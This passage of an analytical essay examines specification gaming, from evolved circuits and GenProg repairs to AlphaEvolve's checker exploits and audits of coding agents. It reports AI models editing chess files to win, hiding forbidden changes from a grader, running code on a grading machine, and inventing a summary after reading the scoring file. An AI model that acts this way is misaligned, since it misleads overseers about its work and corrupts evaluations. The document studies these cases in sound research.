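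To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed the outputs of as many as he could at a constant 0 or 1 without harming performance. Only 32 of the 100 cells had to stay free. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the circuit's output, yet fixing them made the circuit perform worse. One was especially important even though its own output was not connected to anything. Two active signals did pass through that cell. Thompson suggested that such cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling. Later tests indicated that they slightly altered the delays of signals passing through or beside them.

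The timing mechanism is still not fully understood. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell attribute it to a subtle analogue property, possibly parasitic capacitance (the unintended ability of parts of a circuit to store charge). Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced the behaviour.

An FPGA's cells are made of transistors whose voltages can take any value in a range. The chip's designers made the voltages settle quickly at one end of the range or the other, so that engineers can treat them as 0 or 1. For this to work, engineers must avoid some arrangements, such as feedback loops that run without a clock or other coordination. Thompson's circuit was full of such loops. In Dullien's terms, the digital chip is the intended machine, and a voltage on its way from 0 to 1 is a harmless transitory state. A loop that relies on voltages that never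 settle would be in a weird state.

The circuit was also sensitive to temperature, although it worked perfectly over the roughly 10°C range the chip had experienced during evolution. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, the output for the higher tone sometimes dropped to 0 volts. Opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening brought the chip down to 23.5°C, and the output for the lower tone sometimes rose to 5 volts. Temperature affects the components' electrical properties, which were the circuit's only means of measuring time.

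Thompson also loaded the final population onto a different corner of the same chip. The previously best circuit lost about 7% of its score, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score. After 100 more generations, the search had recovered perfect performance. The previously best circuit also did worse on another chip of the same model.

### Thompson's case against design constraints

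These experiments tested an argument about engineering. To design such a circuit on paper, a person would need equations for the electrical and magnetic interactions of every piece of metal and silicon in it. Nobody can do that, so engineers divide a system into parts, limit how the parts affect each other, and design each part separately. Thompson, Harvey and Husbands argue in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* that such constraints exist to make design manageable for humans. An evolutionary search doesn't need them, because it only has to test whether a variation works better.

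If so, engineers use only a small region of what a chip can do. Thompson (1999), in *Explorations in design space*, divides the argument into three hypotheses:

1. Conventional methods never consider most of the possible circuits.
2. Evolutionary algorithms can explore some of the regions that those methods leave out.
3. They can in practice find circuits there that are in some sense better.

The paper calls the first two true and the third a good working hypothesis. The tone discriminator is stronger evidence for the second than for the third. Thompson thought it reasonable to say that a human designer would have needed much more silicon, but conceded that a genius might prove this wrong. Failing on a warm day also makes a circuit worse, and the score didn't measure that.

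Thompson planned to remedy this by testing each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and rewarding it for working on all of them. Candidates could still use unclocked loops and stray coupling, provided they worked reliably. In Wiggins's terms, this changes E and leaves R as permissive as before.

The tone discriminator lies outside the space of conventional digital design but inside Thompson's intended space, because he had set out to let the search use the silicon's physical behaviour freely. By the definition used here, the circuit is a proper attempt and not an exploit, even if he could not have predicted how it would work.

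It is less clear that the circuit transformed electronics. A ban on unclocked loops looks like part of R, because it rules out certain circuits. But if engineers avoid those circuits only because they can't analyse them, the ban belongs to T, the way they search, and the circuits were in R all along. Thompson's paper supports both readings, since it explains the constraints as aids to design but also concludes that "concepts of what electronic circuits can look like need to be broadened", which sounds like a change in R.

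### What a list of configurations leaves out

If the concepts are configurations, Thompson's implemented space is exactly defined. It consists of the 2¹⁸⁰⁰ possible settings of the 1,800 bits, or about 10⁵⁴², of which the search tested at most 250,000. No setting could damage the chip, so Thompson did not have to forbid any.

Such a list would not show what the chip does under each setting. Configured with the same 1,800 bits, the chip distinguished the tones at 31°C but made mistakes at 43°C. If the concepts are working circuits, the implemented space also depends on the temperature, the particular chip, and whatever else affects the voltages, so nobody can draw up a table of it like the one for the track with the missing wall.

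We can still classify a result once it has appeared. A circuit that someone has seen working is in the implemented space, and to decide whether it is also in the intended space, we only need to know what the experimenter would accept. But we can't work out in advance what else the search might find.

### A radio instead of an oscillator

Paul Layzell ran into this problem when he tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. Engineers usually set the timing with a capacitor and a resistor, but Layzell wanted a frequency of 25 kHz without any capacitors. The search connected ten transistors through his Evolvable Motherboard, a board of programmable switches.

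Transistors oscillate only under precise conditions, which random connections almost never meet. When Layzell rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of oscillation, the search had nothing to build on. He therefore also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was just noise. Above 60 Hz, the score was:

*a* + *k* × (*f*ₘᵢₙ / *f*ₘₐₓ) × (*f*₀ − |*f*₀ − *f*|)

Here *a* is the average amplitude, *f* the average frequency, *f*₀ the target frequency and *k* a constant. *f*ₘᵢₙ and *f*ₘₐₓ are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings, so the fraction rewards a steady signal. At 60 Hz or below, a circuit scored only *a*. Layzell foresaw that a circuit might pick up hum from British mains electricity, which alternates at 50 Hz, and chose this limit so that such a circuit would earn no points for frequency.

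Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their signals were weak and fluctuated rapidly in frequency. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory. The readings covered only two milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency, and the radio signals were apparently steady enough for that long to score well.

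Receiving radio requires an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The metal tracks on the circuit board could act as the aerial, and an open switch, with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms, provided the input. When someone held a hand near one of the circuits, its output voltage rose, and the voltage fell again if that person was earthed. This supported the explanation, because an input with very high resistance should be sensitive to a nearby body.

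Judged as an oscillator, the radio was an exploit, because it only passed on a signal that other equipment had generated. A circuit that oscillated at the wrong frequency would have been a failed attempt. Layzell had deliberately rewarded amplifiers as a step towards oscillation, so an amplifier might count as an unfinished attempt, but the radio also earned points for a frequency it didn't generate, which was never the purpose of that reward. The mismatch is partly in E, because the score didn't depend on whether the circuit generated the signal or received it, and partly in R, because the experimenters' picture of the circuit included no aerial.

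Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) contrasts such results with designs from the same experiment "that play within the rules". But some of the genuine oscillators also depended on their surroundings. A few stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. They worked again, with the iron on or off, after the computer reloaded them, but only if it set the switches in the original order. Bird and Layzell suspected that this order left a charge that the circuit needed. Replacing the transistors of a typical oscillator with nominally identical ones changed its frequency by as much as 30%. Layzell still accepted these circuits as oscillators because they generated the signal themselves. So the radio was an exploit because it didn't generate its own signal, not because it used physics that nobody had planned for.

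### A new kind of sensor

Bird and Layzell presented the radio as only the second artificial device to have constructed a new kind of sensor for itself. The first was a 1958 machine by the cyberneticist Gordon Pask, in which electric current grew threads of iron between electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate. Pask supplied more current whenever the machine's behaviour improved, and in about half a day it could distinguish a 50 Hz sound from a 100 Hz one. Nobody had designed a sound sensor for it, but vibration affected how the threads grew. Bird and Layzell were studying how new senses arise, so the unplanned radio suited their purpose, just as skipping to the credits suits the speedrunners who wrote a category that allows it.

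Bird and Layzell also argue that no simulation could produce such a sensor, because its programmer must specify in advance how the surroundings can affect the device. This claim is too strong, because code can permit interactions that its programmer never had in mind, as it did when the simulated creatures gained energy from calculation errors. But a simulator without radio waves can't evolve a radio, and they are right that experimenters simulate only what they think is relevant.

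### Boden on the evolved radio

Boden used the radio to answer critics who deny that AI can achieve real transformation. The critics, who include Howard Pattee and Peter Cariani, accept that a program could improve an existing light sensor. But they say the first light sensor had to come from a physical change that made some organism sensitive to light. They argue that a program could never acquire a new sense, because it responds only to the kinds of input its programmer has provided for.

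Boden accepts that this may be true of pure simulations, but regards the radio as a counterexample for AI systems with physical bodies, showing that genuine transformations can sometimes happen unexpectedly. Boden is unsure whether anyone could cause one on purpose, because too many accidental details may be involved. Boden separates factors the team had not foreseen, such as the ability of circuit boards to act as aerials, from factors nobody could have foreseen, such as the soldering iron and the order of the switches. This conflates two results, since Bird and Layzell report that the iron and the switch order affected the oscillators, not the radio.

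The classification fits the argument about two rule sets, though Boden does not state it that way. The radio counts as transformational because the programmer's list of relevant physical factors did not include radio waves. It was exploratory relative to the apparatus, because the tracks could always pick up radio signals and the switches could always connect them to the transistors.

But Boden compares the result with what the experimenters foresaw, which is narrower than what they would have accepted. By that standard, an oscillator that relied on a soldering iron would have as good a claim to be called transformational as the radio, even though it did what Layzell wanted.

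## Scientific and mathematical searches scored by approximate checks

So far the designer's intent has mostly been implicit, but a mathematical problem has an explicit definition of a valid solution. If a function must never exceed 1, one that reaches 2 is invalid whatever the designer intended, and we can find exactly where a checking program departs from the definition. Some scientific problems are defined almost as explicitly.

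### Carbon atoms at one point and a lens 20 metres thick

William Punch worked with physicists who wanted a new low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms, like the buckyball, a hollow cage of 60 atoms. The search scored each arrangement using the physicists' well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms. According to Lehman and colleagues, the search found a very low energy by putting all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and Punch's team asked why the physics model had not ruled out that case. The physicists patched the model, but the next results also had very low energies and violated a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

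The model evidently did not handle atoms at zero distance properly. Real nuclei repel each other more strongly as they approach, so the pile should have had an enormous energy. Lehman and colleagues do not name the model, but a small error could have been enough. A buckyball has 90 bonds between neighbouring atoms, whereas 60 atoms at one point form 1,770 pairs. If the model simply added up the energies of pairs, and assigned two coinciding atoms 6% of the energy of a bond, the pile would score better than the buckyball.

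The energy model was both the simulated physics and the score. If a concept is any list of atomic positions, the pile is a very bad candidate that received too good a score from the code's E. If a concept is a physically possible structure, the pile is outside the intended space and the mismatch is in R. The physicists' complaint fits the second reading better.

Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved a design for an optical system that was twice as good as the two families of designs an earlier paper had identified as probably optimal. It met the formal specification, but one of its lenses was over 20 metres thick, so the specification must have lacked an effective limit on thickness. No law of optics forbids such a lens, so the design is a proper attempt at an optical system, though a useless one. The mismatch is therefore in E, which did not penalize thick glass, unless a "lens design"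 must by definition be possible to build.

Marc Schoenauer had a similar problem when inferring underground rock structure from the echoes of controlled explosions. A standard measure of fit gave high scores to chaotic piles of polyhedral rocks, which an expert immediately dismissed. The measure compared waves but did not include geologists' knowledge of how rock is usually arranged.

### A function that misbehaves between the test points

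In a small mathematical example, we can write down both spaces completely. Suppose a function *f* must stay between −1 and 1 for every *x* from 0 to 1, and its score is the average of *f*². The best valid score is 1, which a function earns by staying at 1 throughout. The checker, however, tests only *x* = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Now consider:

*f*(*x*) = *A* sin(10π*x*)

At every tested point, 10π*x* is a whole multiple of π, so the sine is zero and the function passes for any *A*. At *x* = 0.05, halfway between the first two points, the function equals *A*. The average of its square is *A*²/2, so with *A* = 1,000 it scores 500,000.

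The system can also write down functions that fail the check, but it discards them, so the implemented space here contains only the functions it accepts:

*I* = {*f* : |*f*(*x*)| ≤ 1 for every *x* from 0 to 1}

*M* = {*f* : |*f*(*x*)| ≤ 1 for *x* = 0, 0.1, …, 1}

*I* lies entirely inside *M*. The gap between them consists of the functions that break the limit only between test points.

Adding points does not remove the gap, because *A* sin(*n*π*x*) passes a checker that divides the interval into *n* equal parts. A finer test after the search is still useful, because the search could not have adapted to it.

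One way to close the gap is to limit how steep the function can be. Every *x* is within 0.05 of a test point, so a function with a slope of at most 2 can differ from its nearest tested value by at most 0.1. A checker that enforces this slope and requires tested values between −0.9 and 0.9 will never accept an invalid function. Another is to allow only functions made of ten flat steps, which ten tests can check completely.

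| Rule | 1 | sin(10π*x*) | 1,000 sin(10π*x*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Valid | Valid | Invalid |
| Eleven test points | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Eleven points with slope limit and margin | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Ten flat steps | Accepts | Cannot represent | Cannot represent |

Both repairs put the implemented space inside the intended one but exclude some valid functions, and the slope limit and margin exclude even the best one.

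### False results from AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses a language model to rewrite programs, runs each new program and keeps those whose output scores well. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes using it on 67 problems. It improved slightly on the best known solution in 23 of them and matched it in 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Georgiev and colleagues also report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited faults in the checkers. One cause they list is the fault in the sine example, where a checker tests a condition only at separate points although it must hold everywhere.

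The first problem concerns how much a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself. For a shift *t*, the overlap is the integral of *f*(*x*)*f*(*x* + *t*). The score is the smallest overlap over all shifts from 0 to 1, divided by the square of the total area under |*f*|. Mathematicians had proved that this ratio cannot exceed 0.411, and the best example reached about 0.37. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and a numerical routine estimated the integrals. Every time, the search eventually produced a highly irregular function with an impossibly high score.

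Numerical integration usually relies on sampling. The function sin²(10π*x*) has an average of ½, but it is zero at all eleven points in the example above, so a routine that used only those points would estimate its area as zero. Because the score divides by an area, underestimating that area can raise the score without limit. Georgiev and colleagues do not say exactly which error their irregular functions exploited. The problem allows any integrable function, so these functions were probably legitimate candidates with false scores, which puts the mismatch in E. The team did not rerun the problem, but would now use bounded step functions with a fixed step size, like the ten flat steps above.

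Another problem, posed by Paul Erdős, is whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. AlphaEvolve looked for a counterexample. Tao (2025) recounts in *math discovery at scale* that the first checker treated distances as equal if they agreed to a high numerical precision, and the search promptly put many of the points in virtually the same place. Two tight clusters of four vertices each can pass such a check. From any vertex, the four in the other cluster are almost equally far away, and if each cluster is a trillionth of a unit wide, those distances differ by at most about a trillionth of a unit.

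Tao describes such results as "not in the spirit of the actual problem". They also don't solve the problem as stated, because it requires equal distances and theirs are only nearly equal. The shape can still be a convex polygon, so by the definition it is a failed counterexample that the code's E counted as a success. The published scoring rule fixes the polygon's diameter at 1 and divides the error in the distances by the square of the shortest side, so a shortest side of 0.001 multiplies the error by a million. With this rule, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex has three others at the same distance from it, which mathematicians already knew to be possible, but it found none with four.

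### Straight lines that no graph could follow

The clearest case concerns graphs, which are sets of points with edges joining some of the pairs. The problem is to find the smallest share of all possible triangles that a very large graph can contain, given its share of all possible edges. Alexander Razborov had already proved the answer, and Georgiev and colleagues wanted to see whether AlphaEvolve could find it. They asked it for 100 lists of numbers without revealing the problem. Each list described a graph. The checker plotted each graph's share of triangles against its share of edges, joined the plotted points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, which the search had to minimise.

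The area came out smaller than the area under Razborov's curve, which is impossible, so the team knew the score was wrong. The plotted graphs were legitimate, but the lines between them passed through combinations of densities that no graph can have.

Two graphs show the error. A graph made of two equal groups, with every possible edge between the groups and none inside them, has an edge density of ½ and no triangles. With three equal groups, the edge density is ⅔ and the triangle density is 2/9. Halfway between them, at an edge density of 7/12, the straight line gives a triangle density of 1/9, or about 0.111, while Razborov's formula gives a minimum of about 0.119. The true curve bulges above the line, and the search had placed its points to cut off as much of these bulges as possible.

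The repair used the fact that, as edge density increases, the minimum triangle density never falls and rises at most three times as fast. A known graph therefore also gives an upper bound at other edge densities. In the example, the two graphs together guarantee only that the minimum at edge density 7/12 is at most 2/9, or about 0.222. This bound is nearly twice the true value, but it is valid, and the search can lower it only by supplying another graph. With the new score, AlphaEvolve converged on the correct curve.

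If the concepts are sets of graphs, everything here stayed inside the intended space and the mismatch is in E. If they are the curves drawn through the graphs, the false curve is outside the intended space. Either way, AlphaEvolve was given only lists and a score, so it could not have taken the intended problem into account.

### Exact and conservative checking

Tao recommends exact arithmetic, or interval arithmetic, which tracks a range that must contain the true value. Where uncertainty remains, the score should be based on the worst case. The team did this for the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest shape that can get round a corner in a corridor. AlphaEvolve described the sofa's movement as a series of positions, so a checker that tested only those positions might have let the sofa pass through a wall between two of them, as the soft robots' cells passed through the floor.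 The team's checker counted only the parts of the sofa that it could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout.

In a three-dimensional version with two turns, this gave a sofa with a proven volume of at least 1.81. Georgiev and colleagues estimate its actual volume at 1.84, and those of the two previous candidates at about 1.74 and 1.77. The conservative check lowered the new sofa's score, but the score still exceeded the estimated volumes of both previous candidates.

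Exact checking can also narrow the search. One problem was to find how often a given number of points can lie on a given number of lines. Because floating-point arithmetic rounds numbers, it can't reliably determine whether a point is exactly on a line, so the team allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts. The search could never find some valid arrangements, because they don't fit on such a grid. In another problem, the team compared a fast but "leaky" floating-point checker with a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions.

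A theorem can sometimes make a tolerance harmless. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 equal spheres in 11 dimensions that all touch a central sphere of the same size, one more than the previous record. The calculated positions had tiny overlaps, but these were small enough to prove that an exact arrangement exists. For certain evenly spread sets of points on a sphere, the team accepted errors below 10⁻⁸ and left the proof for later, so those results are only candidates for now, even though the checks looked similar.

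*Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) evolves controllers and makes exact checking part of selection. On the linear problems, each controller must have a certificate that a program can verify with exact fractions in milliseconds. The program rejects any controller without a valid certificate, however well it performs. This check is conservative, because it can reject a sound controller that has no certificate of the chosen type. For a harder problem involving rotation, a floating-point program admits candidates during the search, and the exact check runs afterwards on every winner that the paper counts. This protects the published results, but the search can still waste effort on candidates that the floating-point program wrongly admits.

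*Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models* (2026) restricts the language model to choosing the structure of a numerical method. Ordinary code then calculates the coefficients, so the model cannot supply ones that only approximately satisfy the conditions. The code also certifies selected results exactly.

Exact arithmetic would not have fixed the graph problem, because a program can calculate the exact area under the wrong lines. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) leaves it to the mathematician to design scores that "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics".

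Enforcing an exact rule can also be a weak point. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) presents a benchmark that forbids numerical approximations where the answer should be a closed formula, but it relies on a language model to spot violations. Georgiev and colleagues also relied on a language model to keep a rule in a guessing game. The model, a cheap one, was given a hidden function and told not to reveal it, but AlphaEvolve's programs evolved questions that got it to include the function in its reply. The team then limited the replies to yes or no.

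### An oversight by the mathematicians

In one problem, the search exposed a mistake in the mathematicians' own understanding of the task. It concerns polynomials whose roots add up to zero, and their critical points, where the derivative is zero. Part of the question is how small a constant α can be if the following must always hold:

sum of |critical point|⁴ ≤ α × sum of |root|⁴

For polynomials of degree 5, Georgiev and colleagues believed that the smallest possible α was 0.6. AlphaEvolve searched for polynomials that would rule out smaller values, but its results pointed to a limit of about 0.543. A polynomial with roots 3, 3, −2, −2 and −2 attains this limit. Its critical points are 3, 1, −2 and −2, so the two sums are 114 and 210, and 114/210 is about 0.543.

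The value 0.6 came from an inequality that is exact only when all the roots have the same size. In the important case of real roots, five nonzero numbers of equal size cannot add up to zero. The team had stated the condition on the roots but missed this consequence. A later proof confirmed the new limit.

The unexpected limit was not an exploit, because the polynomials satisfied the problem as stated. The team had misjudged what its definition implied. When a designer relies on a written definition, that definition should determine what belongs to the intended space, not the designer's expectations.

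### Invalid results and changes of definition

A definition can show that a result is invalid without showing whether it was transformational. Mathematicians once regarded square roots of negative numbers as impossible and later changed the rules to admit them. Boden's kind of transformation requires a result to be invalid under the old rules, so that invalidity cannot be evidence that the result was not transformational.

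The false curve in the graph problem is the correct answer to a different question. Before Razborov found the exact minimum, Béla Bollobás had proved a lower bound on the triangle density. At edge densities between ½ and ⅔, that bound is the straight line in the example above, and it continues as straight lines between the graphs with three, four and more equal groups. These lines also give the lowest area that the faulty score allows. Georgiev and colleagues kept the original question, which asked for the minimum, and changed the score. If they had instead kept the score and asked what straight-line bound no graph can go below, they would have been led to a theorem that was already known.

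## Programs that satisfy the test, and programs that alter it

The functions and graphs that AlphaEvolve proposed could get a false score from a faulty checker but could not affect the checker. Searches for software are different because scoring a program usually means running it, and a running program can fill memory and write or delete files.

### Repairs that passed their tests

GenProg is an evolutionary algorithm that repairs software. A user supplies the program and tests for correct behaviour. GenProg makes altered versions of the code, and the versions that pass more tests produce more offspring. Lehman and colleagues describe a trial by MIT Lincoln Labs on a program that sometimes failed to sort numbers correctly. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order, and GenProg passed them with a version that always returned an empty list.

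Numbers are in order if none is larger than the one after it:

*y*₁ ≤ *y*₂ ≤ … ≤ *y*ₙ

An empty list passes the test because it has no neighbouring numbers that could be out of order. A program that returned 1, 2, 3 for every input would also pass. A correct result must also contain exactly the numbers in the input, but the tests did not check this, presumably because no human programmer would fix a sorting routine by throwing away the data.

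In another project, the fitness function limited how much processor time a program could use, to stop runaway computations. GenProg produced programs that slept forever. Sleeping uses no processor time, so they never reached the limit. Lehman and colleagues do not say how these programs did on the other tests. A program that never finishes should fail most of them.

Both results exploited scoring loopholes, so the mismatch is in E. A repair that lost one number from very long lists would be a failed attempt at sorting, so it would belong in the intended space. A program that returns an empty list is harder to include, because it does no sorting at all, much as the CoastRunners boat did no racing.

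Language models that learn to write code are scored with the same kind of tests. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) calls a patch an exploit if it passes the tests but behaves differently from the reference fix. In 19.4% of 873 runs from one model's training data, the patch passed its tests but differed from the fix on a case that the problem report described. That last condition matters because the reference fix is only a foreseen solution, and a different patch may be just as good. A patch that goes wrong on a case in the report has failed at something the designer explicitly asked for. Many of these patches were probably ordinary mistakes that the tests missed, which would make them failed attempts with undeserved scores, unlike the empty list.

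### A repair that deleted the answers

In a third GenProg experiment, text files held the ideal output, and programs scored better the closer their own output came to it. After several generations, many programs suddenly received perfect scores, although the researchers could see that they were still broken. One program had deleted all the target files when it ran. The scoring function, as written, gave a perfect score when the files were missing, so that program's peers received perfect scores too.

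Suppose the target file contains the numbers 2, 5 and 9, and a program's error is the total difference between its output and these numbers.

| Program | Error before the deletion | Error after the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| A outputs 2, 5, 8 | 1 | 0 |
| B outputs 5, 2, 9 | 6 | 0 |
| C outputs 0, 0, 0 and deletes the file | 16 | 0 |

A and B get perfect scores without any change to their code or output. The empty list did not change the scores of other sorting programs.

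The score depends on both the program *p* and the contents *F* of the target files, so we can write it as E(*p*, *F*). As long as *F* stays the same, we can treat E as a rule about programs alone. Program C changed the rule from E(*p*, *F*) to E(*p*, nothing) by deleting the file.

This challenges the claim that every exploit is exploratory relative to the code, because exploration leaves the rules fixed. If the rules include the target file as it stood at the start, C was the worst of the three programs. It therefore fails the third condition for an exploit, that the code's E rates it as valuable. It did well only under a rule it had created. But if the rule is the whole function E(*p*, *F*), the rule did not change. The function would always have given a perfect score for a missing file, and C was the first program to use that.

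Even if we say that the rule changed, the deletion was not transformational in Boden's sense, because R was unchanged: GenProg could write the same programs before and after it. The deletion changed the value of programs that were already possible, and neither of Boden's labels describes that well.

It also gave C no advantage over any program scored after it, because those all got perfect scores. Selection therefore could not have favoured deletion over many generations, the way it favoured twitching in Sims's swimmers. One program that happened to delete the files was enough to ruin the experiment.

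### Where the implemented system ends

Whether the deletion changed the rules depends on what we count as the system. If the system is the whole computer, deleting a file is one more thing a program can do. If it is the scoring setup the researchers wrote, the program altered it.

The same question applies to the tic-tac-toe player that crashed its opponents with distant moves. It came from a graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin. Its network used exponential functions to choose coordinates, so small numbers inside the network could produce enormous ones on the board. For example, *e*²⁰ is about 485 million. An opponent that stored the board as a square grid of that width would need over 200 quadrillion squares.

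If the system were only the board and its rules, the distant mark would be a poor move and its success would be unexplained. The explanation involves the opponents' memory and the rule that a crashed program forfeits the match. The implemented system therefore has to include everything through which a program's behaviour can affect its score. Dharna and colleagues write that optimization "does not care where the boundary between the system and its surroundings is drawn". In Layzell's experiment, the implemented system included the computers whose radio signals the circuit picked up. In StarCraft, it included the game's built-in AI.

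By this standard, the target files are inside GenProg's implemented system, so deleting them is exploratory relative to it. The narrower boundary, drawn around "the scoring setup", also depends on the designer's purpose, which the implemented space was supposed to leave out. The operating system presumably treated the target files like any others, and they counted as a standard of correctness only because the researchers used them as one. It seems better to use the wide boundary and record separately whether an exploit changed the scores of programs that had done nothing.

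In some systems, a candidate can influence its judge without altering it. Dharna and colleagues describe ACES, in which one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills needed to solve them. The aim was to fill an archive with puzzles for every combination of ten skills. In one experiment, the first model began adding comments that described its puzzles as needing advanced skills, even when the code was simple and unrelated. The second model copied these descriptions into its labels, and the archive filled up with mislabelled puzzles. The labelling model had not changed, and it would still have given a puzzle without such a comment the same label. The researchers then removed the comments before labelling.

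### Changing a chess position

Language-model agents often have command-line access, so they can read and change files. In 2025, Palisade Research had language models play chess against Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any human player. *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* describes the experiment, which included both reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before they act, and models without this training. According to *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), reasoning models including OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 edited the stored game or other files in a substantial fraction of trials. Models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried similar workarounds only after an explicit hint that normal play would not succeed.

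No legal move in chess lets a player rearrange the board at will, so if the task was to win at chess, the edit was outside the intended space and the mismatch is in R. The new position may be possible in chess, but the game did not reach it by legal moves. The exploit is in the transition, as it was when the position on the track wrapped around from cell 0 to cell 5.

The edit also differs from GenProg's deletion. It changed the state of one game, whereas the deletion changed the standard for every program.

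| Exploit | What it changed | Effect on a program that did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Empty list | Its own output | None |
| Distant tic-tac-toe move | The opponents' use of memory | None in later matches, once the opponents restart |
| Edited chess position | The state of one game | None in a new game |
| Deleted target files | The standard for every program | A perfect score |

The models that edited files without a hint are clearer evidence, because telling a model that normal play won't work may sound like permission to try something else. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, call the chess experiment a single toy setting. The experiment shows that some models will alter a game's files when they cannot expect to win, but it does not show how often agents do such things in ordinary work.

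### Counting exploits by coding agents

The exploit rates found in audits of longer and more realistic tasks depend heavily on what the auditors count. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 combinations of model and software on 20 large programming tasks, with five attempts at each, for 1,300 runs in all. A language model read each run and gave it a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.3 marked the first action that looked like an exploit, such as probing the grader or reading a solution file. A score of 0.85 or more meant the agent had submitted work containing a deliberate way round the tests. Agents attempted to exploit the environment or the grader in 13.8% of runs.

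Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) used a stricter definition in *OWE-Bench*, which ran 14 models eight times on each of 26 engineering tasks. A run contained an "exploit attempt" if the agent pursued the score without doing the intended engineering work, for example by altering the evaluation, recovering hidden answers or exploiting a gap between the task and its checks. The agent had to carry out the action, and its commands had to show that purpose. Its stated reasoning could support a finding but was not required, because models differ greatly in how much of it they reveal. Attempts counted even if they were blocked or later undone. The team listed false claims of success and ambiguous cases separately. Language models read every run, and the team checked each counted finding by hand.

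Cole and colleagues found attempts in 38 of 2,912 runs, or 1.3%. They left out eleven borderline cases, such as an agent that took its own measurements with an edited copy of a checker. Including these would raise the share to at most 1.7%. Ten of the 38 came from a task that asked for a program to turn unfamiliar drawings into three-dimensional models. The agents' programs instead returned stored copies of published examples, or pieces of them, chosen by the name of the part type. Cole and colleagues regard these ten as the least clear-cut cases. The other 28 make up 1.0% of all runs.

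This definition covers both satisfying a test and altering it. A program that returns stored examples satisfies the test without changing it. One agent edited the code that collects an agent's changes for grading, to hide changes it was not allowed to make, and later undid the edit. This kind of tampering never raised a score, because the real grader used its own clean copy of the code. Eight attempts of other kinds earned some credit, but Cole and colleagues reset those scores to zero.

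Other audits report very different rates. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports exploit rates from 0% to 13.9% depending on the model, and two of the models tried to change a task's constraints to succeed. *BenchShield* (2026) found reward hacking in 314 of 456 runs (69%), usually after the agent had done some legitimate work.

| Audit | Runs | What it counts | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
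| Desai and colleagues | 1,300 | Any action that looks like an exploit | 13.8% |
| Cole and colleagues | 2,912 | An action whose purpose is clear from the commands | 1.3% |
| *BenchShield* | 456 | Reward hacking at any point in the run | 69% |

The tasks, models and definitions behind these figures all differ, and the last figure also depends on which runs went into the sample. The figures therefore do not show that one group of agents is fifty times as prone to exploits as another.

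Most of the attempts that Cole and colleagues found earned nothing, so they would not count as exploits under the formal argument. Collections of evolutionary anecdotes contain few failed attempts like these, because a variant that tried to delete the target files but lacked permission would have looked like any other low-scoring program. Agents leave a record of their commands, so auditors can see their failed attempts too.

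In an earlier version of a task in *Incident-Arena* (2026), an agent managed to run code on the machine that did the grading, which its testers had not expected. That machine was part of the implemented system, whether or not anyone intended it to be.

### Agents that can describe the task

GenProg had no description of sorting beyond the test results. An evolved program can also depend on being in a test without representing what the test is for, as in an experiment by Charles Ofria that Lehman and colleagues describe. Ofria worked with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves. He wanted to stop them evolving to copy themselves faster, so he measured each mutant in a separate test environment and removed any that were faster than their parents. They eventually got faster anyway. The test always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves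 when they received those inputs.

A language model usually reads a description of the task before it starts, and can often restate it. In one of eight settings that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built, a model had to complete several written tasks, but the file that should have contained an article to summarise was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed the problem, read the scoring file, found that it checked only the format of the answers, and then invented a summary of the missing article.

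Let *I* be the designer's intended space, as before, and let *J* be the set of solutions that the agent itself would count as doing the task. If an exploit is outside *I* but inside *J*, the agent has misunderstood what the designer wanted. If the exploit is outside both, the agent has departed from the task as it understands it. This distinction does not apply to a search like GenProg, which has no *J*.

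An agent that has mapped the whole track through repeated experience, including the gap left by the missing wall, finds nothing aberrant about cell 7. If it also represents the instruction to stay on the track, it can still class that cell as out of bounds. The exploit is then aberrant under rules inside the searcher, which is relevant to Wiggins's condition that a transformational creator be aware of its rules.

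Instructions can help show whether a model misunderstood what the user wanted or knowingly departed from it. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models to skip any task they could not do, the rate of invented answers in the empty-file setting fell to 7% for Grok and below 3% for every other model. Some of the models may have misunderstood the task as requiring an answer, even an invented one. Permission to give up worked less well in coding problems where one test required a wrong output. Explicit instructions not to tailor the code to particular tests also reduced the problem only modestly. A model that tailors its code despite such an instruction can hardly have misunderstood what the user wanted. Most of the models were from 2025, so the rates may not apply to newer ones.

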